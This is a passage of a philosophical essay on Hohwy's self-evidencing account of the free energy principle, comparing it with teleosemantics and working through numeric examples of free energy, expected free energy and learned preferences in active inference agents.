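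The steady-state assumption also fits living things poorly, because they grow, age and exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that the steady-state version covers only things that interact weakly or sparsely with their environment. A newer version avoids the assumption by assigning probabilities to whole paths through time instead of single states. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly does not keep returning to the same states, but it follows a path that is highly probable for a caterpillar. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston and Da Costa, 2022) develops this version and uses it to distinguish several kinds of system. Only one kind, called "strange", can be interpreted as inferring its own actions. Hohwy's argument uses the steady-state version and concerns systems that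 act to maintain themselves.

Given a steady state and a blanket, a theorist can interpret the internal states as beliefs. Each blanket state corresponds to a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over what is outside. Suppose that when a bacterium's receptors are in a certain configuration, the level of an enzyme inside it is usually 3 units and the probability that the water outside contains sugar is 0.7. The theorist can then treat 3 units of the enzyme as encoding the belief that there is sugar outside with a probability of 0.7. This works only if the match between inside and outside is sufficiently regular across all blanket states.

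Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this link between internal states and beliefs is a matter of definition. Ramstead and colleagues note that by "belief" they mean only a probability distribution, not an everyday belief, which can be true or false. So the mathematics alone does not show that the enzyme has content. That takes a further argument, such as Hohwy's claim that the principle also explains norms.

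### Why free energy replaces surprise

A system that could calculate the surprise of each sensation could try to keep that surprise low. Friston holds that no system can calculate it, and the literature contains two separate explanations of why.

Hohwy's explanation is that a system does not know its own model. To find out how probable a sensation is for a system of its kind, it would have to sample every possible sensation, or observe an unlimited number of copies of itself in every possible state, and no finite system can do either.

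Millidge and colleagues give the standard explanation in statistics, that the calculation is too large even for a system that has the model. A generative model assigns a joint probability to each combination of a sensation and its hidden causes. To get the probability of the sensation alone, the system would have to add up these joint probabilities over every combination of causes. With 100 possible causes, each either present or absent, there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations.

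Free energy gets round this sum with the help of a belief, q, which is a probability distribution over the hidden causes and may be quite inaccurate. For a sensation s and possible causes c, free energy is the average under q of

ln q(c) − ln p(s, c|m)

The average gives weight only to causes that q treats as possible, and q can have a simple form that makes the average easy to calculate. By the ordinary rules of probability, p(s, c|m) equals p(c|s, m) multiplied by p(s|m). Putting this product into the expression and rearranging gives

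F = KL(q||p) − ln p(s|m)

p is the exact posterior, p(c|s, m), which is what a perfect reasoner with this model would believe about the causes after receiving the sensation. KL(q||p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The other term is the surprise, so free energy can never be less than the surprise, and the gap between them is the divergence, or the error in the belief. A system that lowers its free energy to some level therefore also keeps its surprise at or below that level.

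The name "free energy" comes from an analogy with physics, but *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes that the quantity is not a physical free energy. One form of the formula includes an entropy, which measures uncertainty in the belief, not disorder in the organism. According to Friston and colleagues, minimising free energy increases the entropy of the belief and usually reduces the entropy of the internal states.

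Using free energy avoids the oversized sum. It is less clear whether it solves Hohwy's problem, because the joint probabilities in the formula come from the generative model, which the system supposedly does not know. Hohwy thinks a system can minimise free energy without calculating probabilities, if its physical make-up causes its internal states to change in the right way. The model is then present in how the system works. Whether the system thereby knows its model matters a great deal for his argument that existing systems infer their own goals.

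### Warm and cold

A small example makes the formula easier to follow. An animal has one temperature sensor, which reads either "warm" or "cool". According to the animal's model, its surroundings are warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. The sensor is unreliable, reading "cool" with probability 0.2 in warm surroundings and 0.8 in cold ones.

The sensor now reads "cool". This could happen in warm surroundings, with a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or in cold ones, with a joint probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The total probability of the reading is 0.26, so its surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats. The exact posterior is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 for warm and 0.31 for cold. The surroundings are probably warm despite the "cool" reading, because the prior probability of cold surroundings is only 0.1.

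Suppose the animal assigns a probability of 0.5 to warm and 0.5 to cold. This belief diverges from the exact posterior by 0.08, so the free energy is 1.35 + 0.08 = 1.43. The animal can reduce it in two ways.

It can change its belief, which is perception. The best it can do is move q to 0.69 and 0.31, which removes the 0.08 and lowers the free energy to 1.35. Perception can't lower it further, because the sensor still reads "cool" and that reading still has a probability of 0.26.

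The animal can also change the reading by acting. If it moves into the sun and the sensor reads "warm", the new reading has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the surprise falls to 0.30. A "warm" reading makes warm surroundings 97 percent probable, so the animal has to update its belief through perception again before its free energy matches its surprise.

| Stage | Belief that it is warm | Surprise | Error in the belief | Free energy |
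|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "cool" | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| The animal updates its belief | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| It moves, and the sensor reads "warm" | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| It updates its belief again | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Perception makes free energy a closer estimate of surprise, but only action can lower surprise itself. Hohwy argues that existing systems need both. A system that only perceived would have accurate beliefs about the conditions destroying it but could not change them. If it acted on poor beliefs, it could reduce its free energy without precisely controlling its surprise.

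Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, which here is 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. Accuracy is the average log probability of the sensation under the belief. With the belief at 0.5, complexity is 0.51 and accuracy is −0.92. With the belief at 0.69, complexity is 0.16 and accuracy is −1.18. The second belief is slightly less accurate about the "cool" reading, but it has lower free energy because it departs much less from the prior.

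In this example, the probability of 0.9 for warm surroundings both describes what the animal usually finds and determines what it acts to bring about. If we swapped the two priors, "cool" would have a probability of 0.74 and the same procedure would send the animal into the shade. The animal's goal, if it has one, is in those numbers, which we assumed in setting up the example.

The example also leaves out how the animal chose to move, which it had to do before the new reading arrived. Models of active inference handle this choice with a related quantity called expected free energy. Surprise also depends only on the sensor, so breathing on the sensor would have reduced it just as much as moving into the sun, at least until some other sensation revealed that the animal was still cold.

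### Self-evidencing

When the animal moved into the sun, it raised the probability of its sensation under its own model from 0.26 to 0.74. In statistical terms, it produced evidence for its model. Hohwy calls this self-evidencing, a term he borrowed from the philosophy of science, where it describes explanations that are supported by the very thing they explain. For example, a detective explains the footprints under a window by supposing that there was a burglar, and the footprints are also her main evidence for the burglar.

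Hohwy's *The self-evidencing agent* extends the idea to living things. The model explains the system's sensations, and those sensations become evidence for the model. Unlike the detective, an animal also brings about many of the sensations its model predicts. Hohwy equates the agent with its model, so that gathering evidence for the model and continuing to exist are the same process. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) puts this informally as the claim that anything that exists actively seeks evidence for its own existence.

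Hohwy recognises that this can look like a vicious circle. A scientist who arranged her laboratory so that only favourable results could occur would not have confirmed her theory. Hohwy argues that self-evidencing can still be compatible with accurate beliefs, and the example partly supports him. The animal's belief that its surroundings were warm became more accurate as its surprise fell. But moving into the sun gave the animal no reason to think that warm places are common, since it had gone looking for one. Such evidence shows that a model fits the sensations a system arranges to have, and provides little information about places the system avoids.

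### A principle and the theories under it

Hohwy treats the free energy principle as a priori, supported by conceptual analysis and mathematics rather than observation. On this view, systems "must" minimise free energy in roughly the sense in which bachelors must be unmarried, because anything that did not would not count as a persisting self-organising system. Looking for experimental evidence for the principle would then be a misunderstanding, although someone could still reject its starting concept of existence or find an error in the mathematics.

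Friston and his co-authors compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. A physicist can use the principle of least action to calculate a ball's path only after adding the details of a particular throw. Similarly, a researcher has to write down a generative model for a specific animal before the free energy principle yields any predictions, and experiments can show that this model is wrong, not the principle itself. Whether an animal has a Markov blanket and something close to a steady state is also an empirical matter. If it has neither, the principle remains true but does not apply to that animal.

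Theories about how particular systems minimise free energy are called process theories. The best known is predictive coding, a theory of perception. According to this theory, higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the difference between the prediction and the signal they received. The higher levels then revise their beliefs to reduce this error, giving more weight to errors in more reliable signals.

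Predictive coding follows from the free energy principle only with further assumptions, for example that the brain treats groups of causes as independent to simplify its task, and that each of its beliefs has the shape of a bell curve. Under these assumptions, minimising free energy amounts to minimising prediction error over the long run. But the assumptions could easily be false of some brains. A belief that an ambiguous drawing shows either a duck or a rabbit, and nothing in between, would have two peaks instead of one. If neuroscientists found that brains routinely encode beliefs like that, it would be evidence against this form of predictive coding but not against the free energy principle.

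Predictive coding could have evolved by natural selection in some animals and not in others because it increased their fitness. Hohwy thinks it would make no sense to say this about self-evidencing, because on his analysis no organism could have existed without it, so selection could not have favoured organisms that had it over organisms that lacked it.

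## The argument that existing systems infer their own goals

Hohwy uses this link between existing and minimising surprise to explain how a system can have standards of its own. He starts from Friston's remark that a system cannot tell which of its sensations are surprising, and that being able to tell would not by itself enable it to avoid them. To tell, the system would have to know its own model, and Hohwy asks how it could come to know that model.

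### The argument in steps

Hohwy's argument can be reconstructed in nine steps.

1. A self-organising system that exists keeps returning to a small set of states. Those states define its model, and relative to that model its average surprise is low.
2. The system can't achieve this by looking up its model. A teacher's labels would only be more input to assess, and wiring alone would not separate correct from incorrect uses of the model.
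3. The system can keep its surprise low without looking anything up, by minimising free energy.
4. Minimising free energy is a causal process. Sensations change the system's internal states, internal states change its active states, and the resulting actions change its sensations. A description of this process covers only what the system would do.
5. The same process moves the system's belief, q, towards the exact posterior, p, so the system approximates Bayesian inference.
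6. Bayes' rule is a norm. It prescribes how much weight to give to prior belief and how much to new evidence, and a reasoner who gives either of them too much weight has made a mistake.
7. What the system would do is therefore, on average, what it should do.
8. The system needs no further standard for following the rule "minimise free energy", because following that rule is the same as existing.
9. An existing system therefore comes to know its model, including which states it expects to occupy. In this sense it infers its own goals.

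Most of the argument concerns beliefs. Hohwy draws the conclusion about goals briefly, when he contrasts his account with teleosemantics.

His heart rate example extends the dilemma in step 2 from beliefs to goals. Suppose an animal's heart usually beats between 60 and 80 times a minute, and one day it beats 150 times. The animal's wiring explains the change and whatever it does next. But the wiring doesn't determine whether the animal expects a rate "between 60 and 80", in which case something has gone wrong, or "between 60 and 80, or 150", in which case nothing has. This is the "dog or sheep" problem again, applied to a state the animal is supposed to maintain.

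Hohwy's solution depends on step 5. The system has no access to the exact posterior, but it can get closer to it, because any change to q that lowers free energy while the sensation stays the same also reduces the divergence between q and p. It therefore doesn't need to understand the norm to approach it. A purely physical process that does this could count as inference, because Hohwy defines approximate inference as bringing a system's states closer to those it would have if it were computing the exact answer.

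Step 8 is meant to stop a regress. A sceptic could ask why the system counts as following the rule "minimise free energy" and not some deviant rule that has matched it so far, as "quus" matched "plus". Hohwy replies that a system could not have followed a different rule at this level and still existed. He connects this to Wittgenstein's remark that someone who runs out of justifications for following a rule in a certain way can only say that this is what they do. On Hohwy's view, the facts about what a system would and should do both reduce to the fact that it exists.

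### How a system can still be wrong

It is hard to see how a system could ever break a rule that it follows just by existing. Hohwy answers that free energy has to fall only on average over time. He says the relevant period should suit the organism but doesn't specify its length. A system tries out different settings for its beliefs, so its free energy fluctuates, and it approaches exact inference only gradually and in fairly stable conditions. A system that normally infers "dog" in front of dogs and only dogs can therefore violate the norm of exact inference by inferring "dog" in front of a sheep one evening.

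Here is an example of this kind of error, with invented numbers. At dusk, the system's model gives a dog a prior probability of 0.8 and a sheep 0.2. A sheep then appears as a pale, blurred shape. The model gives this sensation a probability of 0.3 if the animal is a dog and 0.6 if it is a sheep. The joint probabilities are 0.24 and 0.12, so the exact posterior is 0.67 for a dog and 0.33 for a sheep. The surprise is −ln 0.36, or 1.02 nats.

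| Belief that it is a dog | Divergence from the exact posterior | Free energy | Follows Bayes' rule? | Animal the belief favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.17 | No | Dog (false) |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.02 | Yes | Dog (false) |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.73 | No | Sheep (true) |

A system that reasons perfectly from this model still takes the sheep for a dog. A system that is almost sure it sees a sheep is right but has the highest free energy of the three. Violating Bayes' rule is therefore different from misrepresenting the world. The distribution p, which statisticians often call the "true posterior", is only what follows from the model, and the model can be wrong about how common sheep are.

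Hohwy recognises that a further step is needed. He thinks exact inference is likely to lead to true representations, but he leaves the question open because a violation of the norm is enough for his purposes. This omits part of the original puzzle. The response to the sheep seemed to be a mistake because there was no dog, whether or not the system had weighed its evidence properly.

Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, had already proposed a measure for each kind of error. The first, KL(q||p), is the divergence of the system's belief from the exact posterior, as in the table. They call it subjectively accessible because both q and p belong to the system. The second, KL(p||c), is the divergence of the exact posterior from c, the actual probabilities in the environment. Suppose sheep are as common as dogs in this field at dusk, and the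 model is right about how often each looks like a pale blur. The actual probability of a dog, given the blur, is then 0.33, so the perfect reasoner in the table has an error of 0.23 on the objective measure and none on the subjective one.

Experience can reduce the objective error, because the system keeps adjusting its priors to the sensations it receives. But even with exactly the right probabilities, the system would sometimes favour the wrong animal. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that the most probable hypothesis can be false on a given occasion.

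They preferred these measures to one that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983, which compares the sensations a network predicts with those its environment produces. Two models could predict the same sensations from different causes, so a model could be wrong about the causes and still score perfectly.

The objective measure compares the probability of "dog" in the model with the probability of dogs in the field, so something must already connect the two. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that structural resemblance connects them. A map represents a town because the layout of its marks matches the layout of the streets, and each mark gets its meaning from its place in the whole. Similarly, the "dog" state leads the system to predict barks and expect them to move when the dog's owner takes it for a walk. The state represents dogs because its connections to other states match the connections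 between dogs and other things. Millikan instead matches each signal to the condition that made the response to it succeed.

Any two things resemble each other in some respect, so Kiefer and Hohwy add that the system must exploit the resemblance to function effectively, as a rat does when it uses an internal map to find its way through a maze. This seems to reintroduce goals, because the map is effective only if it helps the rat get where it is trying to go. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, accept that an account of content might need both elements. They combine Millikan's theory with structural resemblance and argue that the main ideas of teleosemantics and predictive processing fit together well.

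### Three senses of "known a priori"

Hohwy objects that teleosemantics presupposes a known goal, such as continued existence. His objection rests on the claim that a system's goals "cannot be known a priori in the sense presupposed by teleosemantics". This phrase could mean several things, and whether the objection succeeds depends on which one he means.

He could mean that the system knows its goal before it infers anything. Teleosemanticists don't believe this, since on their theories an animal does not need to know its own functions.

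He could also mean that the theorist knows the goal before investigating the system. Teleosemanticists reject this as well. Nobody could have discovered what the pineal gland is for without studying it, and philosophers who have read the same research on frogs still disagree about what the frog's detector is for. If anything, this description fits Hohwy's own theory better, since he claims to know a priori that every self-organising system minimises free energy. He could reply that minimising free energy is what it is for a system to exist, not a goal it might have lacked, and that we still have to discover which particular states each system expects to occupy.

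A third possibility, which teleosemanticists accept, is that something fixes the goal independently of the system's present model of the world. The frog's detector has its function because of what helped earlier frogs to feed, and changing what this frog expects would not change that history. Davidson and Swampman have the same model, but on the historical theories only Davidson has goals. On Hohwy's account, they should have the same goals, because systems with the same model expect to occupy the same states.

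This disagreement is real but may be smaller than the case of Swampman suggests. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, argue that Swampman does not minimise free energy when he first appears. Free energy depends on probabilities, which they derive from the system's past, and Swampman has no past. As he survives, he builds up a record of typical sensations, and only then can keeping free energy low explain his survival. On Shea's theory, he would begin to acquire functions in the same period.

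Their argument depends on treating the probabilities as a summary of what has already happened. If we instead derived them from how Swampman's body and surroundings will tend to behave, he would have a model from the start. Hohwy's phrase about the states a system "tends to visit" fits both views. But on either view, facts about the system determine its model before it has inferred anything about that model.

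### Whether the theories are rivals

Mann and Pain also argue that any system that meets the conditions of the free energy principle has proper functions in Millikan's sense. Her definition requires an item to be a copy of earlier items, so they count earlier stages of a single system as the ancestors of its later stages. When a bacterium returns to a state it has been in before, the earlier stage causes the present one to resemble it. The bacterium still exists partly because its membrane affected its surroundings in certain ways at those earlier stages. A drop of ink in water has no such boundary and disperses. The effects that helped the bacterium persist are therefore among its proper functions.

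This also yields an account of content. Mann and Pain treat sensory states as the producer of a signal, internal states as the signal, and active states as its consumer. On this account, an internal state represents whatever must be true outside the system for the resulting action to succeed.

A reviewer complained that this stretched Millikan's notion of a proper function nearly as far as it can go, and Mann and Pain agreed. They offer a weaker fallback conclusion: if things that merely persist, without reproducing, can have historical functions, then systems that meet the conditions of the free energy principle have them. Shea's theory allows such functions, because he counts an organism's persistence among the processes that can stabilise an outcome. Even the weaker conclusion casts doubt on Hohwy's contrast, because if it is right, a system that infers in the way he describes also has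 goals that its history has fixed.

Hohwy also contrasts his view with accounts on which some organisms evolved the capacity to minimise surprise. Given his definition of existence, he is right that no organism could have lacked this capacity, but teleosemanticists can accept this. Although selection cannot favour a capacity that all the competitors share, it can favour one way of exercising it over another. If one kind of frog snaps at small moving things and another snaps only at stationary ones, both minimise surprise in Hohwy's sense, because both exist. But the first kind catches more flies and has more offspring, and its detector gets its function from that difference.

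Hohwy allows for this kind of reconciliation. He suggests that philosophers could treat other naturalistic theories of content as process theories and ask whether they conform to the free energy principle. He considers a full comparison with alternatives such as teleosemantics beyond the scope of his paper.

### Continued existence and reproduction

Most versions of teleosemantics also do not treat continued existence as a system's goal. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and survival matters only so far as it contributes to that. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to breed, stop feeding on the way, and die soon after they spawn. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer, but it would leave no offspring, so selection would not preserve the trait that kept it there. Mann and Pain observe that on Millikan's theory the ultimate proper function of a living system is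 to reproduce, and that minimising free energy is a means to this.

Salmon are also a problem for Hohwy, who holds that if a system's actions lead it into surprising states, the system is ceasing to exist. A breeding salmon's actions lead to its death, but it is behaving just as salmon normally do. If its model includes only the states in which a salmon stays alive, swimming upriver is a mistake. We could instead take the model to cover a whole typical life, as the path-based version of the theory does for a caterpillar. Breeding and dying would then be unsurprising, but the salmon's goal could no longer be to continue existing. The obvious explanation of why salmon typically live this way is that their ancestors reproduced by doing so, and teleosemanticists appeal to this kind of history.

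A defender of Hohwy could say that the system that persists is the population of salmon, not the individual fish. Reproduction would then be a way to minimise free energy, a view that Mann and Pain also describe. This keeps the connection between existence and low surprise, but the goal now belongs to the population, whereas Hohwy's argument was supposed to show that an organism infers its own goals.

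### What existence leaves to be inferred

Hohwy starts by assuming that the system exists. Because he defines the system's model by the states it tends to visit, this assumption already includes a set of expected states. If a system tends to visit states 17 to 21, it expects those states without having to infer anything.

The system still has to infer what is causing its sensations and which policy, or sequence of actions, will keep it in its expected states. In one of Hohwy's examples, an agent that expects not to be too cold infers that it should put on a coat. The agent worked out this goal for itself, so in a clear sense a system can infer some of its own goals. But the agent derived the goal from an expectation it already had. Teleosemanticists can say much the same about a person who wants food and works out that she should go to the fridge.

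When the animal's temperature sensor read "cool", the animal changed its belief that its surroundings were warm from 0.5 to 0.69, but it did not change the prior probability of 0.9, which determined whether it would move towards the sun or the shade. In a footnote, Hohwy distinguishes improving a belief under a given model from choosing between models, then sets it aside. The distinction matters for his conclusion about goals, because the animal could infer the value of 0.9 only by comparing its model with others.

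The "cool" reading had a probability of 0.26 under the animal's own model and 0.74 under a model with the priors swapped, so it favours the swapped model by nearly three to one. If the animal updated its model on this evidence, it would start to expect cold surroundings and have less reason to move into the sun. Something has to protect its expectation of warmth from ordinary learning, and in active inference models that protection depends on how the modeller encodes the agent's preferences.

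Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem, because it determines how to revise a prior but generally not which prior to begin with. An animal that expects warmth and one that expects cold can follow the rule equally well. Steps 5 to 7 may therefore explain how a belief can be mistaken, but they don't explain why one outcome rather than another counts as success. The move to goals in step 9 needs other support.

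Hohwy comes close to this issue when he discusses which systems his argument covers. He excludes machines whose range of actions was set in advance by a designer, because the designer has then done the active inference for the machine. He leaves open whether artificial systems that run active inference algorithms can have norms of their own.

Similarly, natural selection produced the frog's tendency to snap at small, dark, moving things, so the frog's own inference is not the source of this goal. Unlike a designer, selection has no intentions, so appealing to it doesn't make the explanation circular. But if a preset repertoire disqualifies the machine, Hohwy needs to explain why it doesn't disqualify the frog.

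### The 2026 book

Hohwy developed these ideas at greater length in *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (MIT Press, 2026). He still defends self-evidencing by conceptual analysis and mathematics, and still denies that it is a trait some organisms evolved to increase their fitness. He also still holds that agents are self-supervised. In his view, a theory that can't be made to fit self-evidencing assumes that processes outside the agent have already solved the agent's problems. A teacher who supplies labels is clearly such a process. Natural selection would presumably be one too, if it gives an agent its goals.

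The book places more weight on active inference than on predictive coding, and it has a broader conception of rationality. The norm in the earlier paper was Bayes' rule, but Hohwy now models good decisions on inference to the best explanation, in which a reasoner accepts whichever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. Real agents improve their models by trial and error, and he wants to combine a description of how they do this with an ideal of rationality that none of them could compute. In *Self-evidencing agents*, a talk at the University of Melbourne, Hohwy (2026) likewise presented perception and decision-making as forms of inference to the best explanation, and claimed that this unifies normative and descriptive approaches to behaviour.

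Error remains a central question. Hohwy argues that self-evidencing agents are sometimes wrong, but not always. ISPSM (2026), a society for the philosophy of the sciences of the mind, described his position as internalist and representationalist when it announced a symposium on his book. The symposium also covered *A Drive to Survive* by Kathryn Nave, who doubts that the free energy principle can explain what kind of beings we are.

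Hohwy makes a stronger claim about goals than he did in the earlier paper. He holds that agents can explore and shape their own preferences, and even their own selves. He also argues that ethics and value cannot arise from self-evidencing alone, although it leaves room for them.

He treats reduced uncertainty as the basic outcome of action and argues that both usefulness and the value of knowledge emerge from it. But an agent who is certain that the room is cold will still put on a coat. "Uncertainty" must therefore include the surprise the agent would expect from staying cold, and the size of that surprise depends on the temperature the agent expected to have in the first place.

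## Where the preferences of an active inference agent come from

In active inference models, an agent's prior preferences are a probability distribution p(o) over the outcomes o that it could observe. An expectation of being warm, for example, is part of this distribution. The agent acts to bring about outcomes that have a high probability under p(o), so its prior preferences serve as its goals. Whether it can infer its own goals therefore depends on whether it can infer p(o), and from what.

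### Choosing a policy

In the earlier example of the animal with a temperature sensor, free energy measured how well a belief accounted for a reading that had already arrived. To choose between policies, an agent has to assess readings it has not yet had. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, adapt free energy to this task with two changes. They average over the observations that each policy would probably produce, and they put the agent's preferred outcomes into the model. The result is the expected free energy of a policy π:

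G(π) = KL[q(o|π)||p(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

The first term, the risk, is the divergence of the agent's predicted observations under the policy, q(o|π), from its preferences. The risk is zero when the policy would produce outcomes in exactly the preferred proportions. An agent that prefers "warm" readings three times in four therefore aims for that proportion, whereas an agent maximising a reward for warmth would try to get them all the time.

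The second term is the ambiguity. H(p(o|s)) is the entropy of the observations that a hidden state s of the world could produce, and E averages this over the states the agent expects to encounter under the policy. Thick fog is ambiguous in this sense if an animal could see many different shapes in it whether or not a predator is near.

Suppose the animal's preferences assign probability 0.74 to "warm" readings and 0.26 to "cool" ones, as its model did before. It can move into the sun, where it is sure to be warm, or stay in the shade, where it is sure to be cold. Its sensor is right 80 percent of the time in both places. The animal can also enter a burrow that is warm but so damp that the sensor reads "warm" and "cool" equally often.

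| Policy | Predicted share of "warm" readings | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move into the sun | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Enter the burrow | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Stay in the shade | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |

The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to e^−G, here 0.44 for the sun, 0.32 for the burrow and 0.24 for the shade. Another parameter can make the choice more or less decisive. If we swapped the preferences, so that "cool" had a probability of 0.74, the sun and the shade would exchange places in the table, and the same calculation would favour the shade.

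This arrangement also keeps ordinary learning from changing the animal's preference for warmth. When a single prior represented both what the animal believed and what it sought, a "cool" reading counted as evidence against its expectation of warmth. Here p(o) is separate from the animal's belief about its present surroundings, so the animal can become certain that it is cold and still prefer to be warm. The modeller builds in this separation, which Bayes' rule does not require.

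Expected free energy can also be written as the average surprise of the predicted outcomes under p(o), minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. This version makes it easier to see why active inference agents explore. Other things being equal, they favour policies from which they expect to learn more.

The free energy principle does not require the formula to have this form. Sajid and colleagues describe an argument that an agent which minimises free energy must expect to choose policies that minimise it, since otherwise it would infer and pursue policies that do not. They acknowledge that this argument does not determine how to construct the expected free energy. Beren Millidge and colleagues proposed a version without the ambiguity term, but agents that use this version do not seek information. Sajid and colleagues keep the term because they want to model curious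 agents.

### What the agent infers and what the modeller supplies

Sajid and colleagues tested the scheme on a frozen lake simulated as a grid of nine squares. A Frisbee lies on square 6 and a hole on square 8, or the other way round, and the agent doesn't know which at the start. It has up to 15 moves and scores 100 if it reaches the Frisbee. The researchers set its preferences at +4 nats for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, so it expected to find the Frisbee about 3,000 (e⁸) times more strongly than to fall into the hole.

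When the Frisbee stayed in one place for 500 episodes, the agent's average score was 99.88. When the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times during the run, it averaged 98.90, while three reinforcement learning agents averaged between 64 and 67. The active inference agent recovered from each swap after one episode, because its model already included the possibility that the Frisbee and the hole had changed places. The researchers accept that a reinforcement learning agent with explicit beliefs of this kind might have done as well.

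This agent inferred the goal "Go to square 8" for itself, and it inferred a different one after each swap. It did not infer that Frisbees are better than holes. When the researchers removed its preferences, it reached the Frisbee only half the time, since finding the hole would tell it just as much about the layout. In another test, they gave it a preference against the hole and none for the Frisbee. It then avoided both squares until its moves ran out, because either might have been the hole.

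The standard algorithm thus infers a policy given p(o), as Hohwy's agent does when it decides to put on a coat. Inferring p(o) itself would be a separate task. It would require evidence about which outcomes to prefer, and a starting distribution over possible preferences to update with that evidence.

### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, they should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there, where nothing surprising would ever happen, but real animals don't do this. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discussed the puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection, according to a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. He thinks that because such a room has limited appeal,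 perception and action must not be just for reducing surprise.

The usual reply to the dark room problem is that surprise is relative to a model, so even a constant sensation is surprising to an animal whose model gives it a low probability. Animals expect food, warmth and some novelty, and a dark room provides none of these for long. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes this reply in terms of prior preferences, and adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in a dark room.

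Suppose an animal can have three kinds of sensation. It prefers food with probability 0.30, light and movement with probability 0.69, and darkness and silence with probability 0.01. In the dark room it is certain to sense darkness and silence, so the ambiguity is zero, but the risk is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. If it goes foraging, it predicts food with probability 0.20, light and movement with probability 0.78, and darkness and silence with probability 0.02, which gives a risk of only 0.03 nats. For a bat-like animal that prefers darkness and silence with probability 0.98, the risk of the dark room is 0.02 nats.

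The animal's specific preferences explain most of why it leaves the dark room, but not all of it. If it preferred all three sensations equally, the dark room would still have a risk of ln 3, or 1.1 nats, and any place where it expected to learn something would have a lower expected free energy. So curiosity alone gives an agent a reason to leave the room. But once an agent with no preferences has learned all it can about its surroundings, it has no reason to be in one place rather than another. Sajid and colleagues expected their agent without preferences to lose its purposeful behaviour over time for this reason.

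*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a group of related concerns. One is whether the theory can specify which environment an organism moves to occupy, if not the dark room. The model-relative reply assumes that the animal expects food, and so shows that minimising surprise is compatible with foraging. But that expectation is the sort of goal whose source is in question.

### Expectations supplied by evolution

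*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives two sources for the prior beliefs that determine what an agent finds surprising. Some, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, are innate and come from natural selection. Others are learned.

An active inference agent's innate preferences look very much like the functions of teleosemantics. Animals that expected to be hydrated drank, and they left more offspring than animals that didn't, so the expectation exists today because it helped earlier generations reproduce. It therefore has a proper function in Millikan's sense. Papineau would say much the same of a desire for water.

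This history need not be what makes hydration the animal's goal. A defender of Hohwy can distinguish how an animal acquired its preferences from what it is to have them. Selection would explain why the animal expects to be hydrated, but the goal itself would be a feature of the animal's present model.

The two views differ about an animal with unusual preferences. A mouse with a mutation that makes it expect to be dehydrated would avoid water. On a teleosemantic theory, the mechanism that sets the mouse's preferences is malfunctioning, since selection favoured that mechanism because it kept mice hydrated. If p(o) alone determines the goal, the mouse is succeeding as it dries out, because its risk is falling. Hohwy could object that the mouse will soon cease to exist, but that objection relies on a standard outside p(o).

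On either view, an ordinary mouse does not infer that it should prefer to be hydrated. We could describe natural selection as a slow kind of inference in which preferences vary and those that work persist. But then the lineage does the inferring, and each mouse inherits the result.

### Learning preferences by counting

A modeller can also let an agent learn its preferences during its lifetime. The usual method is to place a Dirichlet distribution over possible preference distributions p(o). The agent keeps a count for each outcome and increases it whenever that outcome occurs. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count.

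Suppose an agent can visit two places, L and R, and always recognises where it is. It starts with a count of 1 for each, so it prefers them equally. It then visits L eight times and R twice, which brings the counts to 9 and 3. Its preferences are now 9/12 = 0.75 for L and 3/12 = 0.25 for R. Going to L has a risk of −ln 0.75, or 0.29 nats, and going to R has a risk of −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. There is no ambiguity, so L has the lower expected free energy, and the agent has acquired the goal of being at L. If it had visited R eight times and L twice, it would have acquired the goal of being at R.

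The difference need not come from anything about L or R. Suppose the agent chose all ten visits itself, going to each place with a probability equal to its current preference, as the formula e^−G implies here. This process is called Pólya's urn. With starting counts of 1 and 1, each possible split of the ten visits, from ten at L to ten at R, has probability 1/11. If the agent instead always took the policy with the lowest expected free energy, it would keep returning to whichever place it visited first.

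The counts also make preferences harder to change as the agent gains experience. After eight visits to L and two to R, one more visit to R raises the preference for R from 0.25 to 0.31. After 80 visits to L and 20 to R, one more visit to R raises that preference by less than 0.01.

Sajid and colleagues tried this on their frozen lake. They first removed the agent's preferences and let it learn only how its surroundings worked, and it explored efficiently, without revisiting squares. Next they let it learn preferences from flat starting counts, in ten simulations for each of two kinds of outcome. Some agents repeatedly fell into the hole and came to prefer holes, while others repeatedly found the Frisbee and came to prefer that. An agent that learned about its surroundings and its preferences together was going straight to the hole after five trials, and the researchers describe such an agent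 as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

### How a learned preference could be mistaken

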